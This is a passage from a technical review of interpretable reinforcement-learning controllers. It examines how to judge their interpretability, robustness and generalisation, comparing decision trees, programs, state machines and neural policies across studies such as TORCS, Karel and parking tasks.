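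The newest environment gets the most simulators, and each older one gets 0.4 times as many as the one added after it. Training therefore focuses on the network's latest weakness but still covers earlier ones. In a drone task, when Hudák and colleagues added random environments instead of the worst ones, training became unstable and the robust value of the extracted controllers was much lower.

The next table compares the robust values after one hour, again as averages over ten runs.

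| Set of environments | Environments | States | rfPG | Lexpop (Alergia) | Lexpop (SIG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 12,000 | 380 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
| network | 140 | 4,000 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| avoid | 1,600 | 13,000 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 7,056 | 45,000 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
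| moving_obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

rfPG is better on the two smallest models, where exact gradients are cheap, and Lexpop is better on the larger ones. On "avoid" the difference is small, and the best single run was rfPG's. The most dramatic differences, on the drone and moving_obstacles tasks, need some caution. With more than one node, rfPG could not finish even its first iteration on these models, so Hudák and colleagues limited it to a single node. Its controllers there had no memory at all. The comparison shows that rfPG doesn't scale to these problems, but not how well its controllers would do with more memory and time.

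The guarantee for these controllers is stronger than one for a single model because it holds for every environment in the set, but it doesn't extend to environments outside the set. If the gripper wears down further, to a success probability of 0.1, the two-node controller needs 22 steps on average, and a robust value calculated for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 doesn't cover this case.

### What is lost when memory is cut

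A controller with three nodes can sort histories into only three groups. If the right action depends on finer distinctions, the controller has to compromise. In the delivery example, going from two nodes to one raised the average number of steps from 6 to 8. The loss was small in most of the single environments above. With a set of environments, the controller must remember more, because it has to track both the hidden state and clues about which environment it is in.

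Hudák and colleagues studied this on avoid-large, where the network kept improving during training but the gap between it and the extracted controller grew. To find the cause, they trained a version of the SIG network on the same task without the bottleneck, so that its memory could take continuous values. This version performed about as well as the original network. The imitation was therefore adequate, and the loss came from limiting the memory to at most ten nodes.

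More nodes can reduce the loss, but they also make the Markov chain larger. In the experiments of Carr and colleagues, extra nodes raised the probability of satisfying the specification up to a point, then did little except lengthen verification. Hudák and colleagues found that checking Alergia's larger controllers took up to six times as long as checking SIG's. Removing the limit, as in the test on avoid-large, restores performance but leaves a controller with infinitely many memory states, whose value Hudák and colleagues could only estimate by simulation.

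## How can one tell whether a controller is interpretable?

Hudák and colleagues' controller for the evade-n17 model has only three memory nodes but a table of up to 474,000 rows. Whether it is interpretable depends on what a person should be able to do with it. Researchers have often assumed that programs are interpretable. As *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) points out, nobody seemed to have evaluated this assumption systematically, probably because of the cost and because study participants might need to know how to program.

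### What a person should be able to do

Take the braking robot again, which needs 1 metre to stop but brakes only when an obstacle is within half a metre. A person could show that they understand this controller in four ways:

- Predict the next action. If the obstacle is 0.8 metres away, the robot will drive on.
- Explain a run. The robot crashed because it didn't start braking until it was too close to stop.
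- Find a fault. Half a metre is less than the stopping distance, so the robot will crash sooner or later.
- Change the controller and get the intended effect. With a threshold of 1.2 metres, the robot should stop in time, and it does.

Someone who knows only the controller's rule could predict every action correctly and still not foresee the crash. Finding the fault also requires knowing the braking distance, which is a fact about the environment.

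A good test also needs a comparison, since people may guess an agent's next move well without help. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 participants predicted an agent's next move first without and then with an explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 37 people received explanations and 33 did not, and all 70 were asked what had caused an agent to act wrongly. Both studies tested explanations of an agent's behaviour, but the same designs would work for a controller that people read directly.

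### Editing the parking policy

Inala and colleagues tried the fourth kind of test on their parking policy. They raised the steering angle in the forward mode from 0.35 radians to its maximum of 0.5. They also cut the distances at which the car changes direction, from 0.31 and 0.33 metres to 0.1. After these edits, the car left the space faster.

In the equations of motion, the heading changes at a rate proportional to the tangent of the steering angle, so the first edit makes the car turn about 50% faster in the forward mode. The second edit lets it drive roughly 44 centimetres further on each full leg between the parked cars. A neural policy would be hard to edit this way because no single weight sets the steering angle or the turning point.

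This is evidence of interpretability, but it is limited. The researchers made the edits themselves, on one task, and illustrated the gain with example trajectories. They had also designed the policy's grammar and knew the car's dynamics, so the test doesn't show that an engineer who had never seen the policy would find the same edits.

The faster policy also has a smaller safety margin. At 2.4 metres per second, the car covers the remaining 10 centimetres in about 0.04 seconds. After a failed safety proof, the researchers changed the same two thresholds in the opposite direction, to 0.5 metres. A reader can see which numbers control the margin but can't tell from them how large the margin has to be.

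*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) reports a test in which outside users played Overcooked-AI, a cooperative cooking game, with a computer teammate whose policy was a decision tree that they could inspect and modify. The study took place at a university and used a small, short game. Users may need more time to understand a policy for a harder task.

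### What user studies have found

Few papers on explainable AI include tests with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), a keyword search of 18,254 such papers found only 128 (0.7%) with any human evaluation. These tests seem to be more common in reinforcement learning. Of the 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 55 (23%) included a user study.

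*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports an early study in which 15 people worked out by hand which action each of three cart-pole controllers would take in five states. The controllers were a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network. Participants were faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as more interpretable and usable than the network. The researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic easier, and participants who later saw the full network said they would have given up. The analysis does not cover how many answers were correct.

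*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021) measured correct predictions in a much larger sample of 231 people recruited online. After each of four short clips of a simulated car on a highway, participants chose the car's next actions from five options. They then repeated the task with a description of the car's policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, ordinary text, simplified text with indentation, or a program made of if-else statements.

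People with the tree did best, answering an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people with either kind of text. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and people with little background in computer science made better predictions with it than with either of those. One participant called the program "functionally useless". The tree and the program contained the same logic, so how interpretable a policy is depends partly on how it is presented and who reads it.

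Opinions can also depend on things unrelated to understanding. Before the task, each participant watched a video in which the car either crashed or reached the finish line, with the same policy in both cases. Those who saw it succeed viewed the explanation they later received more favourably, but they didn't predict the car's actions any better. Ratings of trust or satisfaction therefore can't replace a test of what people can do.

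An explanation can consistently mislead people. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants tried to work out which of four goals a game-playing agent was pursuing. With explanations from SARFA, a method that highlights the parts of the screen that influenced an action, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

People may also learn more from watching a controller than from reading about it. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents a tool that lets users describe a pattern of behaviour and shows them clips of it. In debugging tasks, the tool worked better than a fixed summary of the agent's behaviour.

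### Is a tree with several hundred nodes readable?

Since user studies are expensive, researchers often count nodes instead. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong has 769 nodes, of which 384 are tests and 385 are leaves. If the tree is reasonably balanced, a person can find the action for one state in about nine comparisons, which is easy with pencil and paper. But to judge how the paddle behaves in general, the person would have to keep track of 385 regions and how the game moves between them. Tambwekar and colleagues' results don't show that people can do this, because their trees had at most 15 nodes.

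Some of a tree's nodes may be unnecessary. Ringer and Tokic start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and count how often each node is visited during test runs. Their algorithm removes the least-visited nodes in batches and reruns the policy after each removal. If the average reward falls too far, it rejects the batch and tries each half separately, until it finds the nodes the policy needs. On a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the full tree averaged 236.5 points, a tree with 126 leaves averaged 163.5, and one with 32 leaves averaged 206.4. The 32-leaf tree kept 87% of the full tree's reward, though rewards vary so much between runs that its advantage over the 126-leaf tree may be partly chance.

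This kind of pruning may remove a branch that handles a rare emergency, because such a branch gets few visits and may hardly affect the average reward. The tree would then be easier to read because it had lost an important rule.

Ringer and Tokic also acknowledge that the number of leaves may not be a good measure. People might find a large tree with clear attributes easier to read than a smaller one with obscure attributes.

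### What other proxies miss

Program length has a similar weakness, because one line can contain a lot. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives this condition from a program that schedules jobs:

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

If the condition holds, the program gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. According to the paper, this happens when many operations are available (high AO) and their durations vary little (low ST). The signs of two coefficients are consistent with this explanation, but the other three terms can reverse the result. The paper leaves tests with people to future work.

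Another proxy is the number of input features. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) limits how many features the formula at each leaf of a tree may use. In tests on Lunar Lander with eight leaves, performance rose as this limit was relaxed. The number of features doesn't show whether the reader knows what each feature means.

Kohler and colleagues propose two measures to replace node counts. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working it out by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading it all. To make the comparison fair, they first "unfold" each policy into plain Python, written as a sequence of elementary operations. Without this step, policies of the same type got nearly the same score whether they were large or small.

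They applied these measures to about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. Trees did better than networks on computing time, but networks could do better on size. No type gave the best balance of simplicity and reward on every task; a network did best on LunarLander and a tree did best on Pong. The number of inputs was the best predictor of both measures, and none of the policies solved Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs.

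These results agree with some earlier user studies, but Kohler and colleagues didn't test their measures on people. How hard a policy is for a computer to run is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a person to work through. One of their linear policies for mountain car calculates three scores, the first of which is 0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575. Multiplying such numbers is almost as easy for a processor as comparing them, but most people find it much harder.

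The 2023 paper on assessing programmatic policies uses language models instead. One model describes a program in words, and another tries to reconstruct the program from the description. The more similar the two programs are, the higher the score. Deliberately obfuscated programs, which the researchers assumed to be less interpretable, scored lower. But a description that merely repeats each line in words could allow a perfect reconstruction without explaining what the program does.

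### Readable programs need readable inputs

Even a tree with only three simple tests is of little use if nobody knows what its inputs mean. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extracts trees from neural policies that play Atari games. A neural network first reduces the screen to 16 numbers, which the tree takes as inputs. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the tree chooses action 7 because F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08. The researchers asked a language model to explain this decision in plain English, and it answered that F13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs. That is correct, but it doesn't show whether the agent was chasing a pellet or avoiding a ghost.

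The same method gives a much clearer result for LunarLander, whose inputs are physical quantities. The path to "fire main engine" tests whether the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and whether its angular velocity is at most 0.02.

Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to work out the Ms. Pac-Man tree's action in four cases. They measured accuracy, response time and trust, but tested no other type of controller for comparison. The published questions don't match the printed tree, because they give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the tree starts by comparing feature 13 with 0.81. The printed tree is also cut to a depth of three, whereas the reported game scores come from the full tree. The study therefore provides little evidence that people can understand the controller that earned those scores.

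One reply to this objection is to give the program named objects instead of pixels. Kohler and colleagues use versions of Atari games that supply objects and their properties. This works well for Pong, which has 20 inputs, but Breakout has 452. On a real robot, a detector, usually a neural network, also has to find the objects, so the program explains only what happens after detection. For example, the rule "brake if a pedestrian is within ten metres" is clear, but the car won't brake if the detector misses the pedestrian.

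### How faithful is a readable copy?

A readable copy explains its oracle only where the two agree, so researchers usually measure fidelity, the share of states in which they choose the same action:

F = (number of states where copy and oracle agree) / (number of states tested).

High fidelity doesn't guarantee similar behaviour over a whole run. For one LunarLander oracle, Qian and colleagues' tree agreed in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the oracle's reward. A simpler model, logistic regression, agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4%. Because it performed so much better than the oracle, it is a poor guide to how the oracle behaves. Fidelity can also be trivially perfect. One Ms. Pac-Man oracle chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf copied it exactly.

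*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) includes a small test of whether such copies help people. Participants saw a driving robot's camera image and a logic program extracted from its network, then guessed which of two steering movements would come next. They did better than chance, but the camera image may also have helped.

The simplest reply is to let the copy choose the actions. Then its performance matters, not how well it explains the oracle. But researchers have to test the readable version itself. The 2019 study of cart-pole controllers trained "soft" trees, which blend their branches, and converted them into ordinary trees for people to read. After conversion, the average reward barely changed on cart-pole, from 500 to 499.5, but fell from 97.9 to −88 on lunar lander. Topin and colleagues avoid this problem with their exact extraction.

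### Do the nodes of a state machine mean anything?

Each mode in the parking policy has an obvious description, such as "back up until the car behind is 0.33 metres away", because the grammar allows only one simple action per mode and uses named distances in the switching conditions. A machine extracted from a recurrent network has no such restriction, so its nodes may combine unrelated situations, as Danesh and colleagues found in Atari games. In the evade-n17 controller, one node covers so many observations that perhaps no short description fits them all.

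In Lin and colleagues' POMP, each mode's program serves as its description. For machines whose nodes have no description, one could ask people to watch some runs and name each node, then see whether the names help others predict new runs. One could also force the controller into a different node and check whether its behaviour changes as expected. If both tests fail, the diagram doesn't help anyone understand the controller, even though it has few nodes.

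### Short rules, long runs and proofs

The consequences of even a short rule with clear inputs can be hard to foresee. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) replaced neural controllers with short formulas made of basic arithmetic and tuned the numbers in them for high average reward. They tested the formulas on a pendulum and on a cart that has to swing a pole upright. The formulas scored about as well as deep networks on average. But from some starting states, the system kept moving for a long time with very poor rewards, and in some cases it repeated the same motion forever. Their search for such states included simulators with a different time step or calculation method from the one used in training.

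These bad runs were more common with the formulas than with deep networks. The result shows that a person can know exactly how a controller picks each action and still miss a serious failure, because the failure comes from the closed loop between the controller and the system it controls, and the formula describes only the controller. The result covers only two simple systems, and formulas may behave differently from trees or state machines, so it doesn't show that readable controllers are generally worse.

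Proofs about a controller can be hard even when its formula is short. Cyranka and colleagues proved that the bad runs exist using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value. These ranges tend to widen with every step. For one run of 1,000 steps, the calculation needed at least 163 binary digits of precision, compared with 53 in standard double-precision arithmetic.

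Simpler controllers of the same type can be easier to verify. Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random queries per task about whether a policy could ever choose certain actions in a given region of states. When the answer was no, verification was much faster for simpler neural networks. They did not compare networks with trees because the two need different software, so the times would not be comparable.

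A controller can be formally verifiable without being interpretable. The evade-n17 table is far too long for a person to read, but a computer can calculate its exact probability of success. Similarly, replacing "vertical speed" with "F13" throughout the LunarLander tree would not change how long a solver needs to check it, but a human reader would no longer know what the tree was about.

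## What shows that a controller is robust?

Researchers who call a controller robust may be claiming any of four things. Each claim concerns a different kind of change, so a controller can be robust in one sense but not in another.

| Claim | What changes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The action survives small input errors | A sensor reading | A calculation of how far the input can shift before the action changes |
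| The closed loop survives errors in the dynamics | How the environment responds to an action | Complete runs, or a proof, with altered dynamics |
| Performance carries over to unseen tasks | The track, the maze or the starting state | Complete runs on tasks kept out of training |
| Performance holds in the worst case | Which member of a given set is the true environment | The exact minimum over the set, or at least a search for the worst member |

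The braking robot from earlier sections shows that one of these claims can hold while another fails. Suppose it brakes once its sensor reports an obstacle within 1.2 metres. If the obstacle is 1.22 metres away but the sensor reads 4 centimetres short, the error changes the robot's action from driving on to braking, but braking slightly early does no harm. On a wet floor, where it takes longer to stop, the robot crashes even with a perfect sensor.

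### Small errors in the input

Bastani and colleagues define robustness to input errors for one state at a time. A policy π is ε-robust at a state s₀ if

π(s) = π(s₀) whenever |sᵢ − s₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every component i.

Each reading may be wrong by up to ε, and all of them may be wrong at once. The policy's robustness at s₀ is the distance from s₀ to the nearest state where it chooses a different action, since any smaller error leaves the action unchanged.

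This distance is easy to compute for a decision tree. The tests on the path to a leaf define a box in the state space. For each leaf with a different action, we can find the point in its box closest to s₀ by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem computers solve quickly. The smallest of these distances is the answer.

Suppose a decision tree brakes if an obstacle is within 1.2 metres and the speed is above 0.5 metres per second, and otherwise drives on. At a distance of 1.3 metres and a speed of 0.3 metres per second, it drives on. To make it brake, the distance reading would have to fall by 0.1 and the speed reading rise by 0.2. Both readings can shift at once, so the smallest change that makes the tree brake is the larger of the two shifts, 0.2.

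Bastani and colleagues made this calculation for their 769-node Pong tree at five random states. The results ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each took just under 2.9 seconds. A tree produced by plain DAgger had the same score but was ten times larger, and it took 36 to 40 seconds per state. They also trained a separate neural network and analysed it with the verifier Reluplex at the same five states. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of them and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. It also found the distance only to within 0.1, whereas the tree calculation was accurate to 0.00001.

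These times show that trees were much faster to check than networks in 2018. The paper gives no distances for the network, so we can't tell whether the tree tolerated larger errors. The tree's distances are also hard to interpret, because the same ε applies to the ball's position, its velocity and the paddle's acceleration, and an error of 0.5 may be trivial for one and serious for another.

A small distance isn't always a flaw, because any controller that uses more than one action has to switch somewhere, and near that point even a tiny error can change the action. A Pong controller that never moved its paddle would be perfectly robust by this definition but would lose every game. Bastani and colleagues chose this property mainly because they had no model of Atari Pong and could check the property without one.

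For continuous actions, robustness can instead mean that a small change in the readings causes only a small change in the action. Verma and colleagues proved a property of this kind for their acceleration program in TORCS. If the changes between the latest engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next.

One can check this bound by hand. The program multiplies the latest change in engine speed by 48.79, which contributes at most 0.29. It may also switch between its two target speeds, 0.44 and 0.40, which contributes another 0.16. Everything else adds less than 0.03, for a total of about 0.48. Unlike the Pong calculation, this proof covers every possible reading. But the bound is loose, since the commands an earlier section calculated for this program were only about 0.08 in size.

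Verma and colleagues also tested much larger input errors. They made the engine-speed and track-position sensors return an empty reading with a fixed probability, and measured how far each driver got before crashing. They chose these sensors because their programs depend on them.

| Track | Chance of an empty reading | Program | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier track | 50% | 1,976 m | 21 m |
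| Easier track | 90% | 200 m | 17 m |
| Aalborg | 50% | 1,477 m | 71 m |
| Aalborg | 90% | 287 m | 20 m |

The program performed far better than the network, though it still crashed. One possible reason is that it steers more gently, so a single bad reading may push it less far off course. On the easier track, the standard deviation of its steering commands was 0.13, compared with 0.60 for the network.

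### Errors in the dynamics

A controller trained in simulation learns from an approximation, because simulators divide continuous motion into short time steps. There are several ways to calculate each step. The explicit Euler method moves an object using its old velocity, while the semi-implicit method updates the velocity first and uses the new one. If an object is moving at 1 metre per second and accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, a step of 0.05 seconds moves it 5 centimetres with the explicit method and 5.5 centimetres with the semi-implicit method. The difference shrinks as the steps get shorter.

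Cyranka and colleagues used this difference as a mild test of robustness. They took pendulum controllers trained with the semi-implicit method and ran them with the explicit one. The physics was the same, so a robust controller should do about as well. The table gives average rewards over 100 episodes; the best possible reward is zero.

| Controller | 0.05 s, semi-implicit (training) | 0.05 s, explicit | 0.025 s, semi-implicit | 0.025 s, explicit |
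|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula published by another group | −150 | −703 | −318 | −994 |
| Formula tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 | −331 | −1,020 |
| Formula tuned by gradients | −207 | −604 | −431 | −910 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | −157 | −304 | −311 | −290 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −298 | −278 |

The rewards for the shorter step are about twice as large even for the deep network, presumably because an episode then has twice as many steps. The two methods should therefore be compared at the same step length. When they are, the deep network's reward hardly changed, while the formulas lost far more.

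With the first formula in the table, the pendulum settled upright from all 100 starting positions in the training simulator. With the explicit method, some of those positions led to the endlessly repeating swings mentioned earlier.

The results were similar for the cart that swings a pole upright, where a higher reward is better. Changing the method lowered a formula's average reward from 334 to 220 and a small network's from 333 to 273. The deep network's average went from 383 to 381.

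Cyranka and colleagues suggest that robustness increases with the number of parameters. Their results support this for the controllers they tried, but it isn't a general rule. The pendulum policy of Inala and colleagues only checks which way the pendulum is moving, so it is simpler than any of these formulas. It was trained on pendulums of 1 to 1.5 kilograms and still worked on pendulums of up to 5 kilograms, which is a much bigger change than a new calculation method. But its task was easier, because it only had to bring the pendulum upright, not hold it there.

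Another explanation is that the formulas fit their simulator too closely. Cyranka and colleagues tuned their own formulas under only one calculation method, and a formula with few parameters may score highly by relying on details of that method.

### Performance on unseen tasks

Most claims that programs are more robust than neural networks concern new tasks. Let R(π, x₀) be the reward of policy π from the starting state x₀, which here includes features of the task such as the width of a parking gap. Training looks for the policy

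π̂ = argmax E[R(π, x₀)], with x₀ drawn from the training distribution,

and the test measures

E[R(π̂, x₀)], with x₀ drawn from the test distribution.

Inala and colleagues test what they call inductive generalization on a distribution with extreme cases that are absent from training and require the controller to repeat a behaviour more times than before.

They argue that a type of policy must meet two conditions to generalise in this way. The type must include a policy that works on all the tasks, and limited training data must be enough to find that policy. A large neural network can easily meet the first condition and fail the second, because many different networks fit the training tasks equally well and only some of them work on other tasks. Restricting policies to short programs rules out many of the alternatives.

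Verma and colleagues trained three neural drivers on each of two tracks in TORCS. The neural drivers crashed on all four unfamiliar tracks, after an average of 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres depending on the track, while the NDPS programs did not crash on any of them. The researchers took this as evidence that programs transfer better to new environments.

Rajabpour and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. To test this, they trained neural drivers with the reward

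r = β·v·cos θ − |v·sin θ| − v·|d|,

where v is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues changed it to 0.5, which halves the reward for speed but not the penalties. For a car that drives parallel to the track at d = 0.2, the penalty now cancels 40% of the reward for speed instead of 20%.

| Track | Program | Original neural driver | Cautious neural driver | Cautious drivers that finished |
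|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

The cautious neural drivers were tested on the unfamiliar tracks only if they had learned to complete the training track. Most of those tested did well, so neural drivers can generalise in TORCS. On Ruudskogen they were 33 seconds faster than the program.

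More than half of the cautious drivers never learned the training track. Only a third of the 30 drivers trained on G-Track-1 finished a lap of G-Track-2. The program succeeded in all three of its runs, but that is a very small sample. In the later PROPEL experiments, which used 25 random seeds, NDPS was much less reliable.

Slow driving does not fully explain which drivers generalise. On G-Track-1, the program was only 7 seconds slower than the original neural driver and still finished both unfamiliar tracks, while the cautious drivers were 23 seconds slower and some of them failed. The Aalborg results fit the explanation better, since the cautious drivers were faster than the program and all generalised. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that NDPS and PROPEL would stop generalising if they found faster programs for the training tracks, but they did not test this.

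### Larger Karel grids

Trivedi and colleagues made a similar claim for LEAPS. They learned programs on 12-by-12 grids for StairClimber and 8-by-8 grids for Maze, then ran them on 100-by-100 grids. The programs kept their perfect score of 1.00 on both tasks. VIPER's trees scored 0.00 on StairClimber and 0.10 on Maze, and a recurrent network with the same perceptions as the programs scored 0.00 and 0.04, respectively.

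Another neural policy, which received the whole grid as input, also scored zero on both large grids. A network built for a small grid can't take a larger grid as input, so Trivedi and colleagues had to train a new network from scratch on the large grid. Its score shows that the large tasks are hard to learn directly, but not how well a policy generalizes from small tasks to large ones.

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks had the wrong inputs. LEAPS programs can use only a few local facts, such as whether the cell in front is clear. With this information, a policy for Maze can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works in a maze of any size. A network that receives the whole grid may instead learn patterns that occur only in small mazes.

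On a staircase, the robot may perceive exactly the same thing on the way up as on the way down, so local facts alone are not enough. Trivedi and colleagues gave their network a memory to deal with this, but it scored only 0.13 on the small StairClimber grid. Rajabpour and colleagues used a simpler network without memory and added the robot's last action to its input. They trained it with PPO using 30 random seeds.

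| Task | LEAPS, small grid | LEAPS, 100×100 | PPO with last action, small grid | PPO with last action, 100×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The simple network matched LEAPS on the two tasks in the original claim and did better on the other three. LEAPS did not always generalise. Its score on TopOff, where the robot has to add markers to cells that already contain one, fell from 0.81 to 0.21. Both methods almost completely failed on the large grid in Harvester.

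These results are stronger than those from TORCS because they cover every training run, including any that went badly. They suggest that the advantage in Karel came from the choice of inputs, which for LEAPS was built into the programming language. Someone who knows the task still has to decide which facts matter, whether they put them into a programming language or into a network's input.

### Tighter parking spots and longer courses

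Inala and colleagues tested their state machines on six tasks in the main part of their paper. For each task, they trained five policies, kept the one that did best in training, and ran it 1,000 times. A run counted as a success if the controller stayed safe and reached the goal.

| Task | Training | Test | State machine in the test | Neural policy in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | gaps of 12–13.5 m | gaps of 11–12 m | every run succeeded | poor |
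| Quadcopter, obstacles visible | 40 m course | 80 m course | some late collisions | poor |
| Quadcopter, obstacles hidden | 60 m course | 120 m course | some late collisions | poor, also in training |
| Pendulum | 1–1.5 kg | 1.5–5 kg | every run succeeded | good |
| Cart-pole | 5 s, pole length 0.5 | 300 s, pole length 1.0 | every run succeeded | poor |
| Swimmer | segment length 1 | segment length 0.75 | every run succeeded | good |

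Three of these tests change the physics of the system, so they also give some evidence of robustness to such changes. The neural policies still worked in two of the three, but more slowly than the state machines. For example, the neural policy for the swimmer took about 45 seconds to cover a distance that the state machine covered in 35.

The paper's appendix adds two tasks, the two-link pendulum and mountain car, and the neural policies generalised on both. On mountain car, they also reached the top sooner than the state machine. The neural policies failed to generalise on four of the eight tasks overall.

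In an experiment by Inala and colleagues, training on tighter parking spots was not enough for a neural policy to match a state machine. They gradually added narrower gaps to the training set so that it better covered the test gaps, which stayed between 11 and 12 metres. The network's test performance rose at first, then fell, because it began to do worse even in training. The state machine did well over a wide range of training gaps.

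When Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the parking task, the state machines were much less successful. They trained 30 state machines and 15 neural policies, using 100 training starts and 100 test starts for each. They trained the neural policies with DQN, which teaches a network to estimate the value of each action.

| Result | State machines | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts solved, on average | 26% | 86% |
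| Test starts solved, on average | 16% | 18% |
| Policies that solved all training starts | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Policies that solved all test starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

On these numbers, someone who trains one policy and has to use it would do about equally badly with either method in the tighter spots, but someone who can train many policies and discard the failures would do better with state machines. Two state machines and six neural policies solved every training start. Both state machines also solved every test start, but none of the neural policies did. If the two policies that generalised had been a random pair from these eight, the chance of both being state machines would have been 1 in 28. This suggests that state machines generalise better, but eight policies are a small sample.

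Keeping the best of five policies may explain part of the difference from the original result. If each attempt has a 2 in 30 chance of producing a perfect policy, five attempts produce at least one about 29% of the time. At that rate, the original success would not be very surprising, but someone who repeated the experiment would usually fail. The two teams may also have used different settings.

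Selecting policies by training performance is legitimate, since it requires no information about the test. But the result then applies to the whole procedure of training five policies and choosing one. It doesn't show how often a single training run produces a robust controller.

### Tasks that might favour programs

Despite these results, Rajabpour and colleagues argue that the common benchmarks understate the value of programs, because simple neural networks can solve many of them too. They suggest using tasks that programs do easily and networks struggle to learn, such as those that need a stack or a queue, which are basic ways for a program to store a growing list of items.

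One example is SparseMaze, a version of the Karel maze with corridors two cells wide. In the ordinary maze, the robot always has a wall beside it, so it can follow the wall without remembering where it has been. This strategy doesn't work reliably in SparseMaze. To find the shortest route to the goal, the robot has to keep track of the cells it has visited.

Rajabpour and colleagues used FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced a Python program that uses breadth-first search. This algorithm keeps a queue of cells to examine, starting with the robot's own cell and adding the free neighbours of each cell it examines. Because it examines cells in order of their distance from the start, the first route it finds to the goal is a shortest one.

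The program scored 1.00 on both the 20-by-20 training mazes and 100-by-100 mazes. A recurrent network trained with PPO averaged 0.09 on the smaller mazes and 0.11 on the larger ones. The program's result comes from a single run of FunSearch, while the network's is an average over 30 seeds.

A more serious problem with this comparison is that neighbouring entries in the queue may be cells at opposite ends of the maze. A program can examine one right after the other, but a robot would have to walk between them. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the agent can "jump around" in this way.

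The program can do this because it reads the positions of all the walls and the goal from the simulator, then plans the entire route before the robot moves. As far as the published setup shows, the network received only local perceptions and its previous action. SparseMaze therefore compared a program that had a map with a network that had to explore without one. Rajabpour and colleagues had criticised the same kind of input mismatch in the Karel experiments.

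A fairer test would give the program information only about the cells around the robot. The program could still store its path in a stack, explore one branch at a time, and backtrack at dead ends. Rajabpour and colleagues mention such a search algorithm, but the program they tested does not use it. They present the experiment only as a proof of concept.

A later version of the study, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data), puts more emphasis on the neural policies. It attributes much of the reported gap to factors that the original experiments did not control, and concludes that neural policies can match or exceed programs on these benchmarks after a few changes to their training. The Karel results from 2025 clearly support this conclusion. The parking results from the same year support it only for the average success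 rate, since no neural policy solved every test start.

### The worst member of a set

All the results on unseen tasks are averages or counts of successful runs, which can hide a few very bad cases. The robust value addresses this by measuring performance in the worst environment of a set.

Testing randomly chosen environments is a poor way to estimate a controller's worst-case performance. One of the sets used to test Lexpop contains 7,056 environments. If a controller failed in exactly one of them, a test on 100 chosen at random would miss the failure 98.6% of the time. Lexpop avoids this problem by using the tool PAYNT, which calculates the controller's exact minimum performance across the set.

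An exact calculation of this kind requires a finite set of environments with finitely many states. The pendulum's position and speed vary continuously, so Cyranka and colleagues instead searched for bad cases with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many starting states and concentrates on those with the lowest reward. In the training simulator, the worst run it found for the deep network had a total reward of −426 over 1,000 steps, but it found a run with −9,870 for one of the formulas.

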